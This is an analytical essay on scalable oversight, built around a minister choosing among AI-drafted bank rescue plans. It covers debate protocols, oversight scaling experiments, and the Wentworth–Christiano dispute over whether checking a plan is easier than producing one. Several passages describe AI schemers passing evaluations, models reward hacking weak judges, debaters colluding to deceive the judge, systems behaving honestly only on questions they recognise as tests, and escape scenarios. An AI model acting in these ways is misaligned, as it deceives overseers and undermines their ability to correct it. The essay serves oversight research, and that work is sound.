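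The child can't see the applicants' CVs or speak to their former employers, so the child has to rely on tests that an eight-year-old can invent. The child could ask the applicants to explain their strategies and hire the one who makes the most sense. But a sycophant with a terrible strategy may sound best to a child, and a schemer will say whatever gets the job. The child could instead hire the person whose decisions are most like the child's own, but a manager who really decides like an eight-year-old will ruin the company. A trial period wouldn't reliably expose sycophants or schemers either, because both have good reason to make it go well.

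Cotra means this as an analogy for training. Developers reward an AI system for behaviour that looks good to them, and several different motives could produce such behaviour. The child's first test also describes choosing from a menu fairly well. The child has all the formal authority and uses it, nobody breaks a rule, and control of the company passes to the manager anyway. The second test is relevant to a remedy the minister might consider, accepting only plans she would have written herself. She would understand them but give up most of what she wanted from a more capable adviser.

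Developers are better equipped than the child because they can put one system through thousands of tests and try to study its inner workings, but better evidence may not be enough. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes a 2023 version of the story in which Cotra doubts that even references would tell the child who is trustworthy. A child with no adult allies would have trouble judging the referees too. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, by Holden Karnofsky, starts from the same story of the heir and agrees that very capable systems may be hard to test because they could deceive the testers, but it rejects the conclusion that people are therefore doomed.

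### Counting the bits in a pick

One way to make the second camp's claim exact is to measure how much of the selecting the chooser does. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so picking one of *k* options supplies at most log₂(*k*) bits.

Choosing among three plans contributes at most about 1.6 bits. If the proposer searched a million candidates to find those three, narrowing them down took log₂(1,000,000/3), or about 18.3 bits, so the proposer did about 92 per cent of the selecting and the minister at most 8 per cent. Counting the default as a fourth option raises her maximum to 2 bits. But if she is known to sign the plan marked "recommended" nine times out of ten and each of the other two one time in twenty, she contributes only about 0.6 bits.

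The count leaves out the conditions she gave the system before it began. If she set ten independent conditions, such as that no small saver may lose money, and each ruled out half the candidates, she supplied ten bits and left about a thousand plans for the system to search. She can also reject a menu and ask for another. A chooser who works this way does far more of the selecting than one who only picks from the three plans she is given, though she still needs to know which conditions to set.

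Bits don't measure importance, either. A president deciding whether to launch an attack supplies one bit, which may decide between war and peace, while the staff who drew up the timetable supplied thousands. This is a good reason not to treat the 8 per cent as a measure of the minister's control. But a coin toss also supplies one bit, and it could start the same war. Because a pick can matter enormously without involving any judgment, the second camp needs to measure how well the chooser picks as well as how much she selects.

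### What a pick is worth

Animal breeders have a suitable formula, related to what they call the breeder's equation. They use it to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed from the animals they judge best. For a menu, it becomes

expected value of the pick = menu average + *r* × *m* × *s*.

The menu average is the value the chooser could expect if she picked at random. The spread *s* is the standard deviation of the options' true value to her, or roughly how far a typical option lies from the average. The correlation *r* measures how closely her judgment follows true value, where 1 is perfect judgment and 0 is no better than chance. The last term, *m*, is the average value of the largest of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution, and it grows slowly as the menu gets longer.

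Her favourite option is on average *m* standard deviations above her mean rating. Only a fraction *r* of that lead carries over to true value, much as the children of very tall parents tend to be tall but less extreme. Multiplying by *s* converts the result to units of value. The formula assumes that true values and her ratings both follow bell curves, that the options are independent draws, and that the proposer has not selected them to deceive her.

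With three options and *s* set to 1, a chooser with *r* = 0.8 gains 0.68 over drawing lots, and one with *r* = 0.1 gains 0.085. If a typical rescue plan differs from the average by €2 billion in value to the minister, these gains are worth about €1.4 billion and €170 million. Longer menus help both choosers, but the poor judge stays far behind:

| Options on the menu | *m* | Gain if *r* = 0.8 | Gain if *r* = 0.1 |
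|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.25 |

A poor judge who reads all 100 of the oracle's plans therefore does worse than a good judge who reads two. To match the good judge's gain from three plans, the poor judge would need very roughly 100 billion. With only two plans, the good judge picks the better one about 80 per cent of the time and the poor judge about 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

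The gain also disappears if *s* is close to zero, however good the chooser is. If all three plans sell the bank to the same rival, with small differences in the guarantee, the minister has very little to decide. This can happen without bad intent, since the three best results of a thorough search may be nearly equal in value.

Judging can even do worse than drawing lots, because *r* can be negative. Suppose a plan reaches the menu only if its combined score for soundness and ease of explanation is high enough. Among the plans that get through, those that are easier to explain will tend to be less sound, because they needed less soundness to qualify. A minister who trusts the summary she understands best would lean towards the weaker plans, even if nobody meant to mislead her. If that gave her an *r* of −0.3, she would lose 0.25 on a menu of three and 0.46 on a menu of ten. A proposer that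 writes the most appealing summary for the plan it favours could push *r* lower still.

Assuming a bell curve probably makes the minister's position look better than it is, because it makes extreme results very rare. A real menu might include a plan that looks ordinary but contains a disastrous clause, like the one that ties up the savers' fund, and someone whose judgment is good on average can still miss it.

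The formula also lends some support to the first camp. Suppose the plans differ partly in who bears the losses, which the minister judges perfectly, and partly in technical soundness, which she can't judge at all. If the two vary independently, *r* is the square root of the share of the variation in value that comes from who bears the losses. When that share is 64 per cent, *r* is 0.8 and her choice is worth a good deal. A share of 25 per cent still gives an *r* of 0.5. For *r* to fall to 0.1, the share must be just 1 per cent, with technical soundness accounting for the rest. So the claim that she has control in name only holds when the options differ mainly in whether they will work, but it is too strong when they differ openly in whom they help and whom they hurt.

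### When the adviser wants what the chooser wants

The usual reply is that the chooser's weakness is harmless if the proposer is well aligned. If the system searches for plans that serve the minister's aims, the three it offers will be good on average, and it hardly matters which one she signs.

Extending the same arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose the proposer searches a million plans whose value to the minister averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with their true value to her. Its top three plans will be worth about 4.2 on average. They will differ by only about 0.45, so a minister with an *r* of 0.8 adds about 0.3 by choosing, and one with an *r* of 0.1 adds about 0.04. If the proposer's correlation is only 0.5, the average of the top three drops to about 2.3 and a minister with perfect judgment could add only about 0.7, so she can't make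 up for a poorly aligned proposer by choosing well.

Everyday experience also supports this. AI Impacts offers a counterargument to its own case, that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. A driver with a route planner lets it choose nearly every turn and still goes where she wants. But she entered the destination herself, and she will know within the hour whether she has arrived. The minister's brief for a bank rescue is harder to write than an address, and the results of the rescue may take years to judge.

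Accepting this reply also means accepting much of the second camp's case, because the quality of the outcome then depends on the proposer's aims and abilities, and the minister's pick is only a small correction. Whoever made sure that the proposer's correlation was 0.9 and not 0.5 had far more influence over the rescue than she did. She needs to know which correlation it is before she can sensibly relax, but she can't learn that from three well-written plans, just as the child can't tell from a good interview which applicant is a saint.

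The reply also depends on which kind of aligned system the minister has. *AGI Ruin* distinguishes two. One would want exactly what people would want on full reflection, so it would be safe even if nobody could stop or correct it. Yudkowsky thinks human values are too complicated for developers to get this right on the first try. The other would not share people's aims exactly but would be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it. He considers this somewhat less hopeless but still unworkable, because being corrected gets in the way of almost any goal. With the first kind of system, the minister's signature is a formality. With the second, her power to correct the system protects her only if she, or somebody working for her, can tell when a plan has gone wrong.

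## The case that a weaker chooser can be helped to judge

The third camp would give the minister a second AI system as a helper, about as capable as the first, and reward it for finding faults in the first one's plans. She would then have to judge an argument between two experts, which may be easier than judging several hundred pages of contracts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with John Wentworth about how much easier it is to judge a plan than to write one. This proposal is part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are.

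*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes the best-developed method, *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, who picks the winner. Its central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the honest side has an advantage even when the judge knows much less than either debater. The paper presents debate mainly as a way to train AI. A system that practises against a copy of itself should learn to give answers that would survive an attack, and it can then answer without a debate. So the minister could use a proposer trained in this way, or she could hold a debate herself on Sunday morning.

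### A debate over the third plan

Suppose she tells two systems, A and B, that she puts small savers first and taxpayers second, and asks which plan is best. A recommends the third plan, to close the bank, and B recommends the first, to sell it.

A claims that the third plan costs taxpayers least and repays small savers within a week from a fund set aside for them. B objects that the savers will wait two years because the fund isn't available to pay them. The minister can't check either claim yet, so B points to a clause in an annex that pledges the fund to another lender as collateral. A answers that the pledge ends when the bank closes. B quotes the clause's last sentence, under which the pledge lasts until that lender has its money back. The two systems now disagree about the wording of one sentence, which the minister can look up. B wins because it quoted the sentence correctly.

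Under the rules Irving and colleagues suggest, B needs only one decisive flaw, and a debater who switches to a different argument loses. A would have lost if it had dropped the fund and started praising the second plan. A debate can therefore be short even if the plan is long, because the debaters follow a single branch of the enormous tree of possible claims and objections. If each exchange halves the part of the plan in dispute, nine exchanges reduce 500 pages to about one.

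The minister also has to avoid deciding too early. In Irving and colleagues' example, one system suggests a holiday in Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could feel sure after each statement and change her mind at the next. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing left to add, even if she feels certain long before then.

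### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Doubling the length might multiply her work by four or eight, whereas with exponential growth every extra line could double it.

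Let H stand for her judgment. If she answers a question *q* alone, she computes H(*q*), and she can solve the class of problems called P. If one AI system may show her a piece of evidence *x*, she can accept a claim whenever

there is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) is true.

This gives the larger class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a large sudoku. If a second system may then object with *y*, the first wins only if

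there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One of them is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

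A simple case shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose A says that a million small savers hold €30 billion at the bank, and B says the total is wrong. A gives a total for each half of the accounts, and if the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too. B says which one, A splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about the balance of a single account. The minister has to check that A's totals add up and look up that one balance. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends the theory by counting how often the judge must look at the transcript. For every problem in PSPACE, the number of looks need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of looks.

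The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never errs on the small points that reach her. It also assumes that whatever the debaters show her is genuine, so a forged annex would defeat the method. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people. They worry that judges may stick with what they already believed, or fail to understand the final point even after the debaters have narrowed it as far as possible.

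The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" had no human judges. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was to a third program, the judge, which couldn't see the image. One debater was honest, and the other had to commit to a false answer. They took turns showing the judge pixels from the image, six in all. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels but 88.9 per cent after a debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

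### Flaws that neither side can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method on ordinary computers can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so it has to challenge one more or less at random and will probably choose a true one.

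A rescue plan could have the same structure if it depended on a hundred assumptions, one of them false. If the minister requires the critic to identify the false one, the bad plan wins. But if she accepts the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, including a sound one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also appeared without prompting in earlier experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

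*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a partial answer, a form of debate that the honest side can win with limited computing power. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. That loses much of the advantage of narrowing the debate to one clause.

Prover-estimator debate still zooms in on one part of a claim at a time, but it changes the critic's task. The *prover* breaks its claim into parts. The *estimator* states how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a claim that a person can check. If the prover is right about the direction of an error, it gains in proportion to the error's size, and the estimator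 loses the same amount.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate was off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw the same way one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator can maintain that the whole argument fails without knowing which claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find good enough probabilities with computing power comparable to the prover's. But their bound on the estimator's work rises roughly eightfold with each additional part, so the prover can't split a claim into very many parts at once.

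An honest prover must know the answer to every part of its own argument, and the argument must be *stable*. This means that if each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A chain of 50 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 50, and a 2 per cent chance of error in each step could be enough to make its conclusion false.

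When a true claim has only unstable arguments behind it, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, and for training an AI system it probably is. The minister's position is different because her default is insolvency on Monday, so rejecting a sound plan would also do great harm. Rescue plans may be unstable quite often, since one bad clause can undo a hundred good ones. (The version of July 2026 also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in the wrong way.)

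### Debates before AI judges

Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites two studies from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when a weaker judge could see everything the debaters saw. Such studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single AI system argue for one answer.

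The minister faces both situations. She hasn't read the annexes, so a debater can help her a great deal by quoting the collateral clause. She can read the assumptions behind a forecast of what other banks will do, but she can't tell whether those assumptions are reasonable, and the 2024 results are less encouraging for that kind of judgment.

Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps in this second situation, using programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers and five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge. One system proposed a solution, a second system acting as critic said whether it agreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. In three pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critic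 helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and if the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely noting them. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a minister with one day might do as well with a single good critique as with a long debate, provided that somebody checks the critique.

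Debate could also improve the proposer before the minister uses it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge supplying the reward. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model learned to get wrong answers approved. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, as the second camp would expect of a system rewarded for plans that ministers approve. When the same model also played a critic who attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when a program checked the answers.

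This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured longer objections. The limit also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections fully, which would be a serious drawback with a bank rescue.

Debate also becomes less reliable as the debaters pull further ahead of the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger side should win about 10 games out of 11. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other, and then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points stronger in general ability:

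| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a back door in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which each system helps oversee a slightly stronger one. Debate does best partly because, on most of the question sets Engels and colleagues used, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were hardly more persuasive. But a success rate of about one half is poor for a decision the minister makes once, and they find that all four rates fall further as the overseen systems get stronger.

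### Debates before human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge whether claims were true. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds. The copies could cite sources, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it. The researchers concluded that debate helps people assess controversial claims.

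*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects. Each person had to say which of two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft or "mirror life", was true. About half started with a false belief about their topic. In the main condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three arguments of up to 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When participants heard from a single adviser instead, there was no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

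The improvement may overstate how much the debate helped, because the group began below 50 per cent and would have improved somewhat if everyone had guessed again. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, of whom 53 ended up right, and 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9 per cent of the time. Choosing correctly between two options 57.6 per cent of the time corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24 in the formula for the value of a pick. If the minister judged rescue plans that well, choosing among three would be worth about €400 million to her, less than a third of what she would gain with an *r* of 0.8.

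When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent (*r* of about 0.46). Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, though only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident. A cabinet could use these findings by having its members vote separately before they discuss a plan, and by asking for another plan if none of them feels sure. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

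*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same month, tested whether style can win a debate. AI systems argued over who committed the crime in short detective stories. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include more jargon, more words, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the reader's mind. Across 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The order in which the two sides spoke also affected the verdicts.

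An 8.6-point shift is about as large as the margin by which individual judges in Carro and colleagues' study beat chance, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary speeches might have less effect. The effects may also partly cancel if both sides use the same tricks. Judges whose explanations mentioned physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent of the others. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a debate should end with a clause the minister can read for herself.

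### Advisers with the same errors, or a common aim

A critic can't expose a mistake that it also makes. If both systems learned, from the same records, that worried customers leave their money in the bank over a weekend, neither will object to a forecast that assumes this. Goldman's point about agreement among experts therefore also applies to criticism.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested ten panels of three AI judges each. The best panel was right about whether an answer was correct 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 points better than the best model alone, and the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent when the panel mixed models from different developers, but panels built from one model gained nothing. The minister should therefore buy her critic from a different company than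 her proposer, though this won't help with errors that every company's systems have picked up from the same human records.

Engels and colleagues note that debate assumes both sides really compete, and that advanced systems might instead work together to deceive the judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated.

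Irving and colleagues would answer that a debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Even if the same systems meet repeatedly, neither can do better overall by letting the other win. This is a good reply if training has led the systems to pursue only winning debates. But if both have also acquired a tendency to favour plans that give AI systems more work, both would gain when the minister picks such a plan, and the critic could fail to mention its worst clause. She would see a lively debate about some other clause and have no reason to suspect anything.

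### Stated reasons and hidden manipulation

The reasons an AI system gives for a recommendation may not be the ones that produced it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for instance, each debater reasoned before it wrote, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. This is a serious problem for a minister who relies on an AI adviser's explanation for preferring the first plan.

Debate is less exposed to the problem than ordinary advice, because a critic doesn't have to be sincere to be useful. When B quotes the last sentence of the collateral clause, the minister can check the quotation whatever led B to choose it. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater its position, so its arguments can't have been why it took that side, and people still learned something from the debates. Sincerity matters more if the debate ends on a point nobody can check, such as whether other banks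 will panic. The minister then has to decide whose judgment to trust, and knowing how each system really reached its view would help her.

Supporters of assisted choice also argue that recognising manipulation takes about as much sophistication as producing it. Suppose a proposer writes a thousand summaries of the first plan and submits the one most likely to win the minister over. To pick it, the proposer must predict how she will react to each. An equally capable system working for her can make the same prediction about the summary she receives and warn her that it will raise her opinion of the plan more than the facts justify.

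The proposer, though, knows about the 999 summaries it discarded, while the minister's assistant sees only the one it chose and may not be able to tell a manipulative summary from a persuasive but honest one. Over many decisions, the assistant could notice that the errors always favour the same kind of plan, but a bank rescue is a single decision. The assistant would have even more trouble with an argument about values. If the proposer makes a strong case that taxpayers should come before small savers, people have no agreed method for deciding whether the minister has learned something or been misled. This is also a problem for the first camp, which relies on her values to make the choice.

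The argument also requires a trustworthy assistant as capable as the proposer. A minister who had one might ask it to write the plans instead. But she might reasonably trust a system to find faults before she trusts any system to design a rescue, because finding faults is a narrower job and officials can check much of the work.

### From work people can grade to work they cannot

These methods would be less necessary if developers could train an AI system to be honest on questions people can grade and count on it to stay honest on questions they can't. Josh Clymer makes the case for this in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*. He is responding to the worry, which he attributes to Yudkowsky and Wentworth, that people who can't do the research themselves will train AI systems to repeat their bad ideas.

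Clymer suggests that graders score how a system reaches its conclusions, including whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes and identifies what it is unsure about. He suggests they use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, rather than ones like gun control. He compares the graders to the sweepers in curling, who guide a stone that is already moving but can't place it on the target. Developers could then test the result by withholding everything written after 2020 and checking whether the system predicts later events and rediscovers later findings.

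He claims that a system should stay honest on work that people can't grade if it starts out roughly as earnest as a normal human employee and if copies of it can watch one another for signs of change. He doesn't claim that honesty will carry over by default. A system trained to make its reasoning look good to people might gather excellent evidence about the minimum wage and then tell politicians what they want to hear.

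Commenters on the post disputed both conditions. One argued that many systems would be neither earnest nor scheming, and might have goals that shift with their surroundings. Clymer answered that people have such faults too, and that human institutions still tend to improve over time. The commenter replied that people have long experience of how other people go wrong and almost none of how AI systems do. Another commenter thought Clymer had misunderstood critics, who use "sloppy work" to mean work whose faults are hard to see. Clymer answered that a system trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them in its own work, at least the kinds that human graders can recognise.

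The hardest objection for the minister is that a system may be able to tell which questions people can grade. Her officials could ask a system with no knowledge of the world after 2020 about the bank failures of 2023 and compare its forecasts with what happened. But a system that recognised those questions as a test could answer them accurately and still be less careful, or less honest, about the three plans on Sunday. One commenter thought developers could prevent this only by withholding so much knowledge that the system might no longer be much use for research.

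## Whether judging a plan is easier than producing one

A critic or a debate can help the minister only if judging a plan takes much less ability than producing one. She must be able to follow an objection she could not have found, or recognise a sound plan she could not have written. Supporters of assisted choice think people can usually do this, but those who think she has control in name only doubt it, at least for the plans that matter most.

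### The intuition from P and NP

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second (Cook, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, 2024). A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works (Wei, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*).

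Computer scientists distinguish between P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class of problems whose answers it can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving it again. Most experts believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. People often take this as support for a general rule that judging is easier than producing.

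John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. The conjecture that P ≠ NP covers only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. The minister therefore can't apply it to bank rescues unless she knows that rescue plans are also easy to check.

His counterexample concerns whether a program eventually halts or runs forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello". But no method can decide for every program whether it halts, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose somebody built a perfect checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it halts and halting if the prediction is that it doesn't. The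 checker would be wrong about that program, so it couldn't be perfect.

The example compares two different tasks, because the author of a program can choose an easy case while the checker must handle any program it is given. A commenter on the post offered a less extreme version. Multiplying two primes is easy, but telling whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes may require factoring it. If the author also provides the two primes, checking is easy. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Wentworth on similar grounds. She argued that P and NP classify problems and allow any valid form of proof, and that with the right form, checking is never harder than solving. How hard a plan is to check therefore depends partly on what the minister requires its author to provide with it.

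Some claims about a plan are hard to prove. One quotation can show that a plan contains a harmful clause, but showing that it contains none may require checking every clause and every way the clauses interact.

### Sending back whatever one cannot check

Paul Christiano replied to Wentworth that a chooser doesn't have to judge every possible proposal. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is over by a ten-millionth of an inch, he can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it with very precise instruments. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, he can tell the programmer to try again. Turing proved that no checker works for all programs, but Christiano wants only one program that he can see will halt.

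The minister could follow the same rule and accept only plans that her officials can check. She would lose little by doing so if good, checkable plans are common. Suppose officials need 20 minutes to find out whether they can check a plan, so they can go through 72 plans in 24 hours. If one plan in 50 is both good and checkable, they have about a 77 per cent chance of finding one in time. If only one in 1,000 is, the chance drops to about 7 per cent.

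If every good plan is hard to check, the rule of refusing plans she can't check leaves her insolvent on Monday. Suppose that, compared with insolvency, an uncheckable plan gains her €10 billion if it is sound and costs her €20 billion if it isn't. She should sign it if the chance that it is unsound is below one in three. If she could have a simpler, checkable plan worth €6 billion, she should choose that once the chance exceeds about 13 per cent. Refusing the uncheckable plan therefore costs her little when she has a decent checkable one, but a great deal when she doesn't. In either case, she needs to estimate how often unchecked plans turn out to be unsound, which she could only do from a track record or outside tests.

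Wentworth objected instead that the rule catches only plans that look doubtful. A system working against the chooser would search for a plan that seems obviously fine to him, so he would have no reason to send it back. Christiano answered that someone else could very probably point out the mistake, and then the plan would no longer seem obviously fine.

### Reviewers, fraud and contracted code

Christiano thinks most people's intuitions come from everyday delegation and have little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replied that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano pointed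 out that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and argued that people delegating to AI need only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

A meaningful chance of detection is much more useful when the work is repeated. If each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a dishonest contractor, 20 independent inspections have a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing him at least once. The minister is choosing only once, for one bank on one Sunday, so her chance stays at 30 per cent.

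Wentworth's other example is software. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his 2024 account of the dispute, he imagines outsourcing part of an app and getting back a lot of code. He wants to know whether the code does what he needs and whether it has security holes. Programmers have tools to prove that code meets a precise specification, but Wentworth says writing the specification usually takes at least as much work as writing the code. Writing one also requires him to know what he wants, which he often doesn't.

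Christiano accepts that finding a vulnerability is hard, because an attacker can put all his effort into hiding it in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But he says that once a second AI system points it out, checking the claim is easy. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same argument about AI-written code in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Christiano had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. He found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody showed them where to look. He asked Wentworth for a vulnerability that would be hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

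Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has pointed out a real flaw in the other's case. A commenter noted that juries could be unreliable for other reasons, such as unclear instructions. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. In software, someone who can't explain a flaw can still prove it exists by exploiting it.

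Christiano has the stronger case on software, where a critic can demonstrate a flaw. The minister's critic can quote a clause, but it can't cause a banking panic to prove that a forecast is wrong. Another commenter raised a difficulty that applies to software too, which is that someone who keeps fixing the problems an AI system reports still doesn't know whether any remain.

### Household goods and an air conditioner

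Wentworth believes that most things in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. Because buyers don't notice the faults, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He expects research that people delegate to AI systems to have unnoticed faults too. A commenter objected that anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable without being able to make one. Wentworth answered that a badly arranged desk and screen may feel fine at first but cause a sore neck hours later, and that working out why takes some effort.

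He and Christiano tried to settle one case with thermometers. A portable air conditioner with one hose blows hot air out of the window, and warm outdoor air leaks into the room to replace it. A second hose avoids this by drawing in outdoor air to carry away the heat. Wentworth thought that buyers would never choose the one-hose design if they understood the problem. Christiano estimated the share of the cooling that leakage undoes as

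(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022) set out the test in advance. In the comments, Christiano estimated that using an air conditioner with one hose instead of two causes a loss of 25 to 30 per cent when cooling a room from 90°F to 80°F. By that estimate, the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures should be 33 to 43 per cent larger with two hoses than with one. Wentworth expected it to be about 100 per cent larger.

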